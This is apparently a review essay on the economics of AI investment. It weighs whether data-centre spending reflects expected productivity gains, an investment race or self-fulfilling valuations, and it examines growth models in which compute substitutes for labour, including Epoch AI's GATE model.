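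Wachter and Wachter infer the yearly probability of an AI boom after 2030 from share prices. The S&P 500 index of large US companies pays dividends of about 1 per cent of its price, so investors who require an 8 per cent return must expect dividends to grow by 7 per cent a year. A 4 per cent yearly chance of a boom that adds 169 per cent to productivity produces that growth on average. This method attributes the expected growth of the entire stock market to AI booms, and it is sensitive to the required return. If investors demand a premium of 3 percentage points for holding shares, rather than the 5 that Wachter and Wachter assume, the probability falls below 3 per cent.

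In the scenario with no further boom, firms need to spend only $441 billion a year to replace what wears out, 60 per cent less than the 2027 estimate. Spending could therefore collapse after 2028 even if every firm had judged the technology correctly, so a collapse would not by itself show that the investment was a mistake.

### A race for a few dominant positions

A firm may also build more capacity than the technology justifies in order to take business from its rivals. In *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, Rungcharoenkitkul models AI investment as a contest in which firms commit capital to win one of a few dominant positions.

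A textbook contest, simpler than his, shows the incentive. Let n firms compete for total profits V. A firm that invests x, while all firms together invest X, expects the share x/X of those profits. It chooses x to maximise

V·x/X − x

When every firm does this, they invest V(n − 1)/n in total. Five firms competing for $1 trillion would each invest $160 billion, win $200 billion and keep $40 billion. If all five halved their investment, their shares would stay the same and each would keep $120 billion. But a firm that halved its investment alone would see its share fall from 20 to 11 per cent and would keep only $31 billion, so no firm cuts back.

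The prize in this example is fixed, so the investment creates nothing. But AI capacity is useful, so Rungcharoenkitkul measures excess investment against the socially efficient level. He calibrates his model to company accounts and disclosed deals, and finds that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount under a conservative baseline. The ratio rises to about three when demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more computing when its price falls. Extra capacity then adds little to the sector's total revenue, and more of each firm's gain comes from its rivals.

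At a ratio of 1.5, a third of all spending is excess, or about $250 billion of the $755 billion forecast for 2026. At a ratio of three, the excess is about $500 billion. The same ratios also imply a smaller boom than Wachter and Wachter infer. If only two-thirds of the spending from 2024 to 2027 reflects what AI can productively use, their formula gives a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.7. If only one-third does, the factor is 1.2. Combining two very different models gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that rivalry could account for a large part of the apparent optimism about AI.

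In response to this objection, Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each firm separately, as if that firm expected to be the sole survivor and ignored its rivals. The implied factor is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the implied jump in productivity is large even when calculated firm by firm.

This does not remove the problem, because a single firm's z can rise through a larger market share as well as through better technology. If five equal firms in a market that is not growing each expect their share to rise from 20 to 54 per cent, each wants 2.7 times its present capital, though none expects any progress in AI. Their expected shares add up to 270 per cent, so most of them will be wrong.

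Market power can also reduce investment, because a dominant firm may hold back capacity to keep prices high, much like the single owner of power stations in the model of the Texas grid. Its spending would then understate its expectations for AI. Five firms building for overlapping markets look more like competitors than monopolists, but this could change once a few of them dominate.

Over-investment makes a bust more damaging. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, firms commit early to gain a head start and finance their investment with debt and stakes in one another, which makes a bust more likely. If revenue disappoints, they have to sell specialised hardware that few others want, and the losses grow with debt. Only a strong improvement in the technology's productivity can sustain the boom. The BIS annual report warns that firms also sign long contracts to secure scarce power and chips, and that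 these contracts expose them further if demand falls short.

Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers also make demand hard to judge. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, describes how large cloud companies buy shares in AI developers, which then commit to years of purchases from the same companies. For example, Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate for Amazon is partly based on capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to use, and Amazon is an investor in Anthropic.

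These commitments also vary in how firm they are. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) separates signed contracts from announcements and letters of intent. It lists OpenAI's $300 billion, five-year agreement with Oracle as a reported contract with undisclosed terms, and describes the commonly cited totals of $800 billion or more for circular deals as sums of firm and less firm items.

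### Share prices that help to justify themselves

Caballero (2025), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, which he revised in May 2026, shows how investors' confidence could bring about the conditions that make it correct. His model has workers, who spend all their wages, and capitalists, who own all the capital and save a larger share of their income as they grow richer. Output is

Y = A·C^α·(1 + γM)^(1−α)

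The total capital stock K consists of conventional capital C and AI capital M. A is general productivity. Human labour is set to 1, and each unit of AI capital does the work of γ units of labour, up to a cap on how much AI the economy can use.

Normally each addition to capital earns less than the one before, because the same workers are spread across more machines. While AI is spreading through the economy, firms can add conventional capital and AI labour in proportion, so the return on capital stays constant. The return starts to fall again once AI reaches the cap.

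Investment depends on Tobin's q, the ratio of capital's market value to the cost of replacing it:

growth rate of K = ψ·ln(q) − δ

The parameter ψ (psi) measures how strongly investment responds to valuations. A high ψ means low adjustment costs. With ψ at 0.5 and depreciation at 10 per cent, capital holds steady when q is 1.22 and grows by 10 per cent a year when q is 1.5.

The return that capitalists require also changes. In the long run it is

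R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where W is their wealth, ρ (rho) is the return they would require with almost no wealth, and θ (theta) sets how quickly it falls as they get richer. AI moves income from workers, who save nothing, to capitalists, who save a lot. The additional saving lowers R, and a lower R justifies a higher value for the same future profits.

An economy with these features can settle at either of two levels of capital. In an illustrative example, α = 1/3, A = 1, γ = 0.15, AI capital is capped at 10 units, ρ = 5 per cent and θ = 0.17, with ψ and δ as above. One steady state has 3 units of capital, no AI and an interest rate of 3.1 per cent. The other has almost 20 units of capital, AI at its cap and an interest rate of 1 per cent. Technology and preferences are the same in both. A third steady state lies between them, but it is unstable.

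The economy can move from the low level to the high one only if investors come to expect the high one. Share prices then jump, q rises, and firms invest. As AI spreads, the return to capital holds up and capitalists grow richer, and eventually the interest rate falls. By the end, q has returned to its usual value and the capital stock is much larger. This transition is possible only if adjustment costs are moderate. If they are too low, valuations cannot rise far above the cost of building new capital, and if they are too high, capital builds up too slowly.

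The high prices along this path are rational because the profits that support them do arrive, but only if investors stay confident. If they lose confidence partway, prices fall, investment stops and the economy can slide back to the low level, even though nothing about AI has changed.

Caballero aims to show when such a path can exist, not to forecast AI's effect on growth. As motivation, he cites an estimate that AI-related companies had gained roughly $19 trillion in market value since the release of ChatGPT. The mechanism requires a shift of income to capital owners that is large and lasting enough to lower interest rates. Government borrowing or wider lending spreads could cancel that fall in rates and remove the high-capital outcome.

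### Chip lifetimes and what a rack earns

Faster obsolescence can also eliminate the high-capital outcome. In the example above, raising depreciation from 10 to 12 per cent a year is enough, because AI capital then never earns its cost. The threshold depends on the example's other numbers, and more productive AI would raise it. But AI hardware loses about 25 to 30 per cent of its value a year, so the high-capital outcome needs much higher returns than it would for longer-lived capital such as railways.

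Because the hardware is short-lived, owners must replace a quarter or more of it each year to keep the same stock. The assumed lifetime also affects what can be inferred from spending. If chips last six years, the 2022 figures imply a larger initial stock, and Wachter and Wachter's factor falls to 2.3. If they last three years, it rises to 3.0.

Accounting lives are weak evidence of how long chips last, because companies estimate them themselves. If a company writes off $100 billion of servers evenly, the annual expense is $16.7 billion over six years or $33.3 billion over three. Reported profit differs by $16.7 billion a year, although the cash paid is the same. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that lives set too long could inflate profits and share prices for a time, followed by an abrupt correction. Such an error would also affect how much firms build in Caballero's model, where share prices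 drive investment.

Rental prices are more informative. The $4.5 million rack that Carpinelli and colleagues describe costs about $190,000 a year to run, including $105,000 for electricity. At October 2025 prices, it rented for at least $6.6 million a year, so they estimate that it would pay for itself in around one year. They lacked the data on overheads, idle time and discounts on long contracts needed for a precise figure.

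Under Wachter and Wachter's break-even condition, with a four-year life and a 15 per cent required return, the rack has to earn about $2 million a year including running costs, so the lowest quoted rent could fall by 70 per cent before the investment failed to break even. With a two-year life, it has to earn $3.1 million, and the rent could fall by a little over half. Rents this high are hard to reconcile with the assumption that the last dollar invested only breaks even. Either firms expect rents to drop steeply as new capacity opens, or large customers pay much less than the quoted price.

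Because running costs are low, an old rack is also worth keeping on as long as it rents for more than $190,000 a year, under 3 per cent of the 2025 price. The main reason to remove a working rack is that a newer one could make better use of its power connection. Long waits for grid connections may therefore shorten the lives of chips by making existing connections more valuable.

Carpinelli and colleagues think worries about the return on AI hardware may be overstated, because the hardware pays for itself quickly and older chips remain useful. They are more concerned about the strain on free cash flow, since a lasting rise in demand for computing commits the firms that supply it to replacing their hardware often.

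They also compare data centres' output with their cost. If a new facility runs at full capacity and pays for itself in about a year, its yearly revenue is of the same order as the investment in it. Computing services could then soon add about as much to GDP as data-centre construction has. In support, they report that the three largest public clouds earned around $350 billion over four quarters and were growing by well over 20 per cent a year, although conventional cloud services probably still brought in most of that revenue.

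How much of the value of AI services counts directly towards GDP depends on who buys them. A consumer's chatbot subscription or a foreign firm's use of a US data centre counts as final output. A carmaker's purchase of computing is an intermediate input, which is counted only as part of the value of its cars. Carpinelli and colleagues find no data on the split between final and intermediate use, and assume that most services go to final users because few businesses outside the AI industry had adopted AI widely.

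When OpenAI rents computing to train a model, the national accounts record the spending as research and development, which is a form of investment. A data centre can therefore be full, profitable and adding to GDP while its main customer's spending is part of the same investment boom.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Income from customers outside the AI industry would be the best test of the belief in progress. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the $1.67 trillion of capital that firms want has to earn about $670 billion a year before depreciation. The spending was justified if outside customers supply that much while capacity grows and rents fall. If revenue comes mainly from AI developers that the cloud companies finance, it remains unclear whether the spending was justified.

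Share prices could help to detect an investment race. When one firm announces a large new data centre, its rivals' shares should rise if investors take the news as a sign of growing demand for AI, and fall if they expect the firm to take business from those rivals. It would also be evidence of a race if a firm raised its spending after a rival's announcement with no change in orders from its own customers.

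The order of events in a downturn would also help distinguish the two explanations. If firms in a race have overbuilt, capacity should sit empty and rents should fall before firms cut investment. If confidence falls, as Caballero describes, investment should drop while data centres are still full. A rise in interest rates caused by something unrelated to AI, such as the 2026 oil shock, could provide a test, though heavy borrowers in a race would also cut back.

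Tests for bubbles are less useful for telling these models apart. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, review statistical methods that detect explosive growth in prices, and caution that these cannot prove investors irrational. On Caballero's path the price of capital equals the value of its future income, so there is no bubble, even if the price is fragile. Interest rates distinguish the models only in the long run. Wachter and Wachter expect AI to raise the safe rate by about half a percentage point, while in Caballero's model the rate stays high early in the boom and ends up lower.

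The 2025 rents are good evidence that demand was real at the time, but they provide little evidence about over-investment, because they come from a period of shortage and much of the capacity firms have paid for since is still under construction. The largest projects take around two years to build, so the data centres that firms started in 2026 will not affect rents until about 2028.

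## Growth models that treat compute as labour that can be built

Wachter and Wachter treat AI as a jump in productivity, and Caballero lets AI capital do people's work only up to a cap. Without a cap, investment can enlarge the workforce as well as the stock of machines, so growth can speed up a great deal even if technology does not improve.

### Why growth changes when investment can add workers

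An economy with a fixed workforce gains less and less from adding capital. If capital's share of output is 30 per cent, doubling the capital stock raises output by 23 per cent, and quadrupling it raises output by 52 per cent. Depreciation rises in proportion to the stock, so eventually all saving goes on replacing what wears out. After that, only better technology can keep output growing.

Compute that replaces workers removes this limit, because saving can then pay for both machines and workers. An economy that doubles both can run a second copy of everything it already does, so output doubles. Each dollar of capital therefore yields the same output however large the economy becomes. The formula Y = aK is based on this assumption, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* offers a way to estimate *a*, the output per dollar of capital, from the cost of an AI worker.

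### Deriving the growth rate

Output in the model is

Y = A·L^α·K^(1−α)

L is the number of workers, K is the dollar value of all other capital, and α is labour's share of output. A is productivity, which stays constant. The economy saves a share s of its output. It spends a fraction f of this saving on AI workers, at c dollars each, and the rest on other capital. If both wear out at rate δ, the stocks change according to

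dL/dt = s·f·Y/c − δL

dK/dt = s·(1 − f)·Y − δK

These equations leave out human workers, who become a negligible part of L as the number of AI workers grows. In balanced growth L and K expand at the same rate, which requires L/K = f/((1 − f)·c). Putting this ratio into either equation gives

g = s·A·f^α·(1 − f)^(1−α)·c^(−α) − δ

Only the term f^α·(1 − f)^(1−α) depends on how the economy divides its investment. The slope of its logarithm is α/f − (1 − α)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = α. If labour earns 70 per cent of output, growth is fastest when 70 per cent of investment goes into AI workers, whatever they cost. The growth rate is then

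g = s·a − δ, where a = A·α^α·(1 − α)^(1−α)·c^(−α)

Here a is output per dollar of capital, where capital includes AI workers valued at their cost. If α = 0.7, halving the cost of an AI worker raises a by 62 per cent.

### What an AI worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu calibrate A to the US economy of 2019, with output of $20 trillion a year, capital of $70 trillion, 180 million workers and α = 0.7. This gives A ≈ 2,337. To calculate the cost of an AI worker, they start with Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²² operations a year. They assume that AI software uses compute as efficiently as the brain does, and that a dollar of hardware supplies 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year. An AI worker then costs $15,000.

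At that price a is about 1.5 a year, five times the 0.29 of the actual US economy. The reason is that duplicating the entire US workforce would cost only $2.7 trillion, less than 4 per cent of the value of the capital it works with. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if output rises by 30 per cent a year. Without depreciation, the model reaches this rate if

c ≤ $150,000·s^(10/7)

At $15,000, the condition holds if the economy saves about 20 per cent of output, an ordinary rate for a Western country. The table shows other values for both numbers.

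| Cost of an AI worker | a | Growth, 20% saved | Growth, 40% saved | Growth, 40% saved and 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 7.6 | 152% | 304% | 274% |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 30% | 61% | 31% |
| $30,000 | 0.93 | 19% | 37% | 7% |
| $115,000 | 0.36 | 7% | 15% | −15% |
| $150,000 | 0.30 | 6% | 12% | −18% |

*GATE* gives the H100 chip's performance as about 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar, which implies a cost of $30,000, excluding the data centre. A $100,000 robot body for each worker would raise the $15,000 cost to $115,000. The $150,000 case corresponds to a higher estimate of the brain's computing rate, or to software a tenth as efficient as the brain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite hardware prices halving every 2.5 years, which would cut the cost of an AI worker to a tenth in just over eight years.

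The negative rates mean that AI workers and machines would wear out faster than they could be replaced, so the economy would fall back on human workers. But the last column overstates how fast buildings and ordinary machines wear out, since they last much longer than chips. If AI workers wear out at 30 per cent a year and other capital at 5 per cent, 30 per cent growth at the $15,000 price requires a saving rate of 34 per cent. At a saving rate of 20 per cent, growth is about 10 per cent.

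Construction delays also matter more than the paper suggests. Its analysis of delays sets a = 2/3 per year, which appears to be the inverse of the 1.5 implied by its calibration. With a = 1.5 and a saving rate of 20 per cent, an average delay of 18 months cuts growth from 30 to 22 per cent. The economy would have to save 29 per cent of output to get back to the 30 per cent threshold.

Firms would start buying AI workers long before growth became explosive. In the calibrated economy, a worker earns about $78,000 a year and capital returns 8.6 per cent, so an AI worker is worth buying at any price below roughly $900,000, ignoring depreciation. At that price, accumulation alone produces growth of less than 2 per cent a year if people save 20 per cent of output, so widespread and profitable replacement of workers is compatible with ordinary growth.

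### Hanson's version with falling computer prices

As early as 2001, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, added machine workers to human ones in a standard growth model. His production function is

Y = A·(H + U)^α·K^β·M^γ

H is human labour, U is machine labour, M is ordinary computers and K is other capital. While computers are expensive, U is zero and wages rise with output. Once computers are cheap enough to replace people, investors buy machine labour until a human worker earns no more than a computer that could do the same job. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, though people who own capital can still grow richer.

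With computer prices halving every two years, Hanson finds that growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year. His exponents after the change add up to 0.77, so doubling all inputs less than doubles output. If computer prices stopped falling, his formula would therefore give growth of about 4 per cent, even with machines doing all the work. Erdil and Besiroglu get 30 per cent at constant prices because they assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output.

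### When compute is suddenly scarce

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of AI workers and other capital. The economy would start with far too few AI workers. If the US put all its saving of $4 trillion a year into them, it could buy 267 million in the first year at $15,000 each. Yet Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million. A rush to buy would raise the price of compute, which their model holds fixed.

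*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a shortage of compute by treating compute as specific capital, which investors cannot convert from other machines. Output in the model requires many different tasks, and doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. At first, machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Then a breakthrough makes it possible to automate some of the human tasks, but nobody has yet built the compute to do them.

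One unit of compute replaces one unit of labour, so the first unit of compute earns a worker's wage. This is far more than other capital earns, so all new investment goes into compute. As compute accumulates, it pushes people out of the newly automatable tasks and into the remaining ones. Wages fall, and the return on compute falls with them. Other capital earns more, because there is now more labour and compute for each unit of it.

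Once people have left all the newly automatable tasks, additional compute no longer displaces anyone but still makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages begin to recover. The return on compute continues to fall until it equals the return on other capital. After that, investors invest in both, the two returns decline together and wages keep rising.

The table applies their equations and parameter values to an illustrative case in which machines do 61 per cent of tasks and half of the rest suddenly become automatable. The stock of other capital is constant in the first three rows.

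| Stage | Output | Wage | Yearly return on compute | Yearly return on other capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any compute is in place | 100 | 100 | 140% | 16% |
| When people have left the newly automatable tasks | 149 | 55 | 78% | 35% |
| When the two returns become equal | 162 | 65 | 42% | 42% |
| When returns are back at 16% | 333 | 276 | 16% | 16% |

Wages return to their starting level only after the total capital stock has grown by almost 80 per cent. How long this takes depends on saving and on how quickly suppliers can deliver. The model leaves out building delays, which would keep both wages and the return on already existing compute high for longer after the breakthrough. Cloud rents in late 2025, at 1.5 to 2.2 dollars a year per dollar of capital, look like the early part of this process, but a temporary shortage would produce high rents even if AI replaced no workers.

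Wages recover only if some tasks remain human. Under full automation, a worker permanently earns only what a unit of capital earns, and Korinek and Suh find long-run growth of 18 per cent a year. Their result fits the same formula, g = s·a − δ, with a = 0.5 and depreciation of 10 per cent. The saving rate is 56 per cent because households in their model save more when returns are high. With a = 1.5 and depreciation of 30 per cent, households with the same preferences would save about 59 per cent of output, rather than the 20 per cent in the first calibration. Actual saving could be higher or lower, depending on who receives the income from AI.

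### If some tasks stay human

Growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is, in the words of Aghion and Jones, "essential and yet hard to improve". Suppose machines do most tasks at almost no cost but people must still do a fraction h of them. In the task model of Erdil and Besiroglu, output then rises by a factor of at most

h^(−1/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution σ measures how readily the economy can use more of one task in place of another, and here it is below 1. If h is 10 per cent and σ is 0.5, output can rise a hundredfold, which over 15 years is growth of 31 per cent a year. If h is 25 per cent and σ is one-third, output can rise eightfold, or 14 per cent a year over the same period. In both cases the rapid growth ends, and growth then depends on how fast people improve at the tasks they still do.

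The hundredfold and eightfold increases both depend on displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks and doing them equally well. If the workers cannot move, the increases are only tenfold and twofold. A bottleneck of this size could easily prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider such numbers pessimistic, and add that the last tasks to become automatable are the most valuable, so much of the growth could come late.

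People may want humans to keep doing some jobs. Hanson calculates that if such jobs keep a 5 per cent share of output, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of 18. His formula assumes an elasticity of 1, so a scarce human task never holds back the rest of the economy. Governments could also reserve jobs for people. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages grow fastest if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 9 per cent a year. In their simulation this prevents the collapse in wages, but the economy eventually loses nearly all the output that full automation would have allowed.

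Another worry is that nobody would buy the output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique of the Erdil and Besiroglu paper, argues that people remain the final consumers, and that even the rich have only 24 hours a day in which to consume. Erdil and Besiroglu had already considered the related question of whether consumption per person could rise very far without new technology. They pointed out that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude. They also noted that chip production and energy use could grow explosively even if human tastes held back measured GDP.

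### Fixed resources and diminishing returns

Investment cannot produce more land, and minerals and sunlight are also limited. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the formula Y = aK works only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1. With any lower exponent, growth from accumulating capital alone eventually fades.

How quickly growth fades depends on the exponent. Suppose capital initially grows by 30 per cent a year. With an exponent of 0.95, which corresponds to a 5 per cent share of output for land and other natural resources, capital still grows by 24 per cent a year after the stock has increased a hundredfold. With an exponent of 0.8, it grows by 12 per cent a year at that point. A small departure from constant returns therefore slows growth only slightly for a long time, while a moderate one rules out sustained explosive growth.

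Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the natural-resource share below 5 per cent and allow productivity to improve at a steady rate. Long-run growth then equals productivity growth divided by 1 − κ, where κ (kappa) is the exponent on capital. If productivity grows by 1 per cent a year, output grows by 1.5 per cent a year in an ordinary economy, where κ is about one-third, and by 20 per cent in an automated one, where κ is 0.95. With a fixed resource, growth in this case depends on new technology but can still be very fast.

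The resource share could rise sharply, though, if nothing can replace the scarce resource. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use grew in step with output at 30 per cent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 28 years. Such limits allow a few decades of explosive growth at most, unless energy efficiency improves. They also hurt workers before they hurt owners of capital. In a simulation by Korinek and Suh where a fixed resource earns 10 per cent of output, wages peak after about ten years, even though some tasks are never automated.

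### If AI workers are imperfect substitutes

AI could transform growth even if it is an imperfect substitute for human labour. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once capital has caught up, but if their skills differ, the existing workers gain on the whole from the exchange. Likewise, if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 1 but finite, capital accumulation can drive growth by itself and wages rise rapidly, even as labour's share of output falls towards zero. If the elasticity is below 1, scarce human labour again limits output.

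AI workers also need equipment, and the growth formula may overstate how productive they would be with little of it. If an AI worker costs $15,000, the mix that maximises growth has only $6,400 of other capital per worker, compared with about $390,000 in the US in 2019. The production function Y = A·L^α·K^(1−α) implies an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and capital, which makes such a large shift from capital to labour quite productive. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey of US estimates that puts the elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87.

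Recalculating the model with those values and the same 2019 data lowers a from 1.5 to between 0.5 and 1.2. Without depreciation, 30 per cent growth requires a saving rate of 25 to 58 per cent. At the low end of the range, making AI workers ten times cheaper raises a only from 0.51 to 0.68, and even free AI workers could not raise it above 0.77. The estimates come from economies where labour was scarce and capital per worker changed slowly, so they may understate how much AI could reorganise production. But if they are roughly right, the cost and building time of factories, power stations and other equipment would soon matter more for growth than the price of compute.

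## The GATE model of compute investment

Erdil and Besiroglu take the price of an AI worker as given. *GATE*, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, also models the investment that makes AI workers cheaper and more capable. In the model, investment in chips and research increases the supply of effective compute. Some of this compute trains larger AI systems that can do more kinds of work, and the rest runs them. The additional output pays for more investment. The model assumes that a planner who knows the future decides each year how much the world invests and in what, to maximize the value of consumption over time.

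### How spending becomes compute

In slightly simplified notation, the stock of compute changes according to

dQ/dt = H·J − δQ

Q is the stock of compute, in operations a year. H is hardware efficiency, the number of operations a year that one dollar of chips performs. J is the yearly value of new chips at their normal price, which excludes any premium for buying quickly. The depreciation rate δ is 30 per cent a year, based on a study which found that the 18,688 graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, so the rate may be too high.

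Buyers who want compute quickly pay more than the normal price. Their total spending I is

I = Q/(χbH) · ((1 + bHJ/Q)^χ − 1)

The exponent χ (chi), which is 4 by default, sets how steeply the cost rises. The timescale b is 2 years, based on the construction times of 635 chip factories. The evidence for the exponent is weaker. Epoch AI set it well above the 2 it uses for ordinary capital because the supply chain for AI chips is unusually hard to expand.

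Suppose the world's computing capacity is 10²⁹ operations a year, which would cost $100 billion at the normal price of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations a year. Expanding that capacity by 50% in one year requires chips worth $50 billion at normal prices, but costs $188 billion. Doubling it in one year requires chips worth $100 billion at normal prices, but costs $1 trillion. Buying twice as many chips raises total spending more than fivefold because the average price rises from 3.75 to 10 times the normal one.

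| New compute a year, as a share of the stock | Growth of the stock after depreciation | Average price, as a multiple of normal | Price of the last unit, as a multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 3.75 | 8 |
| 100% | 70% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 170% | 39 | 125 |

The formula applies to all new hardware, including replacements, so keeping the stock constant costs 2.3 times the normal price, as the first row shows. This is odd because routine replacement should put little strain on suppliers.

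Ordinary capital is much easier to expand in the model. If investors spend an amount equal to the value of the existing stock in one year, they get 73 cents of new ordinary capital per dollar, but only 37 cents of new compute. (The paper's text says that about 70 per cent of such spending on ordinary capital is lost, but its equation implies 27 per cent.)

Heat sets the final limit on compute. Usable compute is

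Q / (1 + Q/L)

where L is 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. Epoch AI derived it by assuming that chips reach the best efficiency possible with present technology and use 1 per cent of the energy the Earth receives from the sun. That is about 100 times the energy people use today, so the heat limit is irrelevant to the electricity shortages that data centres now face.

### Why better software helps sooner than better chips

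Research raises both hardware efficiency H and algorithmic efficiency S. For hardware, the equation is

growth rate of H = θ · B^λ · H^(−φ) · r

B is yearly research spending and θ (theta) is a constant fitted to recent progress. The exponent λ (lambda) is 0.14, so ten times as much spending raises the growth rate by only 38 per cent. The term H^(−φ), with φ (phi) at 0.077, makes progress harder as chips improve. The last factor, r, starts at 1 and falls to zero as hardware approaches a physical ceiling of 100,000 times its starting efficiency.

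The equation for software has the same form, but further gains become harder to find more quickly because φ is 0.32. Hardware efficiency initially grows by 27.5 per cent a year and algorithmic efficiency by 70 per cent. After a tenfold improvement in each, the same research spending would yield annual growth of about 18 per cent for hardware and 25 per cent for software. The software figure assumes that algorithms can become at most 10,000 times more efficient than in 2025. That limit comes from the paper's list of defaults, but its text gives 100,000.

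Effective compute, C = QS, then changes according to

dC/dt = C · (growth rate of S) − δC + S·H·J

The growth rate of S multiplies the whole stock C because better algorithms also run on chips that are already installed. H affects only the last term, which covers new chips.

If new compute each year equals 50 per cent of the stock, doubling algorithmic efficiency immediately doubles effective compute. Doubling hardware efficiency at the same spending raises new compute only from 50 to 68 per cent of the stock, so net growth of the stock over the next year rises from 20 to 38 per cent.

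The increase to 68 per cent is probably too small. The adjustment cost in the formula depends on how many operations buyers add, not how many chips, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two chips. But a factory doesn't need to double in size to make chips that are twice as fast. If the cost depended on the number of chips, new compute would rise to 100 per cent of the stock.

The asymmetry also affects when it pays to invest. Investors who expect better chips next year have a reason to wait, but expected software progress gives them none, because chips bought today will be able to run the better algorithms.

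### From compute to automated tasks

The planner divides effective compute between training and running AI systems. The size of the largest training run, R, grows by whatever compute goes into training:

dR/dt = D(t)

The model treats training as one continuous run, whereas developers train many separate systems. This simplification makes little difference if training compute grows exponentially, because the most recent additions make up most of the total.

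GATE starts with a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. In the model, AI can do every task once it reaches about 3 × 10³⁶ effective operations, although Epoch AI gives a plausible range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹. More computation on each task can substitute for some training. The maximum increase, 100,000 times as much computation per task, has the same effect as a training run 316 times larger, so full automation needs an actual training run of about 10³⁴ operations.

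AI can do 10 per cent of tasks at the start. This share begins to rise when the training run, including the boost from extra running time, reaches about 4 × 10³⁰ operations. After that, each tenfold increase in compute automates another 15 per cent of tasks. AI can do 30 per cent of tasks once the largest run is nearly 5,000 times its starting size.

Running the systems also takes compute. An AI worker needs 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest. At the starting efficiency and normal prices, compute for the hardest task costs about $1 million per worker, far more than the $15,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu assume. Better chips and algorithms then reduce this cost.

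In GATE, AI workers and people perform tasks, which combine with ordinary capital to produce output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. By default, displaced people move freely to tasks that AI cannot yet do.

### What the planner chooses

A computer program searches for the best plan by adjusting the planner's choices for many decades ahead until further changes no longer help. According to *GATE*, the world in the model's default results invests more than 10 per cent of its output in compute, about 50 times the level when Epoch AI released the model. Compute and research together immediately take about 20 per cent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Even with low returns to research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its historical rate of 3 per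 cent.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, in the model, the best investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion and world output grows by 23 per cent in 2027. Growth can exceed 20 per cent when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks, but growth above 30 per cent requires AI that can do 50 to 70 per cent of them. Potlogea and Ho are sceptical of these dates and call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely.

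Growth is so fast at 30 per cent automation because AI takes over new tasks quickly, even though the remaining human tasks still limit output. With the default elasticity, an unlimited supply of AI workers at 30 per cent automation would raise the economy's total labour input to 1.9 times what it would be at 10 per cent. If other capital stayed the same, output would rise by about half, equivalent to a little over two years of growth at 20 per cent a year. Growth would then fade unless AI learned to do more tasks or the capital stock grew. The result therefore depends on how fast the planner can enlarge the training run and how easily the economy can substitute one task for another.

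The model cannot show growth fading permanently, because Epoch AI assumes that enough compute will eventually automate everything. It also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, which would make growth faster, and the need for robots to do physical work, which would make it slower. The model assumes that training data are unlimited and that every effective operation is equally useful however large the training run. *GATE* cites a study finding that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ operations. Even if algorithms became 10,000 times more efficient, the run needed for full automation would require about 10³⁰ raw operations, within that range.

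Epoch AI's guide to the model warns that the output is not the institute's own forecast. It recommends using the model to study general patterns, since the numbers are much less reliable. The search for the best plan can also go wrong, so users should check whether a surprising result holds after a small change in the inputs. Later, in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of the institute's researchers said the model had more than forty parameters and a "clunky" solution method.

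### Why actual spending is so much lower

The $25 trillion recommended for 2025 is about 65 times the total capital spending of the five largest US builders that year. Potlogea and Ho attribute the size of the recommendation to the value of the work AI could take over. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value, so automating sooner is worth a great deal.

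A rough calculation shows why the planner invests so much. Suppose that full automation is ten years away and worth $50 trillion a year. The planner discounts future consumption at 5 per cent a year plus 1.45 times the growth rate of consumption per person. The growth term is included because people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer. If consumption per person grows by 3 per cent a year, reaching automation one year earlier is worth about $20 trillion today. If it grows by 10 per cent, the value falls to about $7 trillion.

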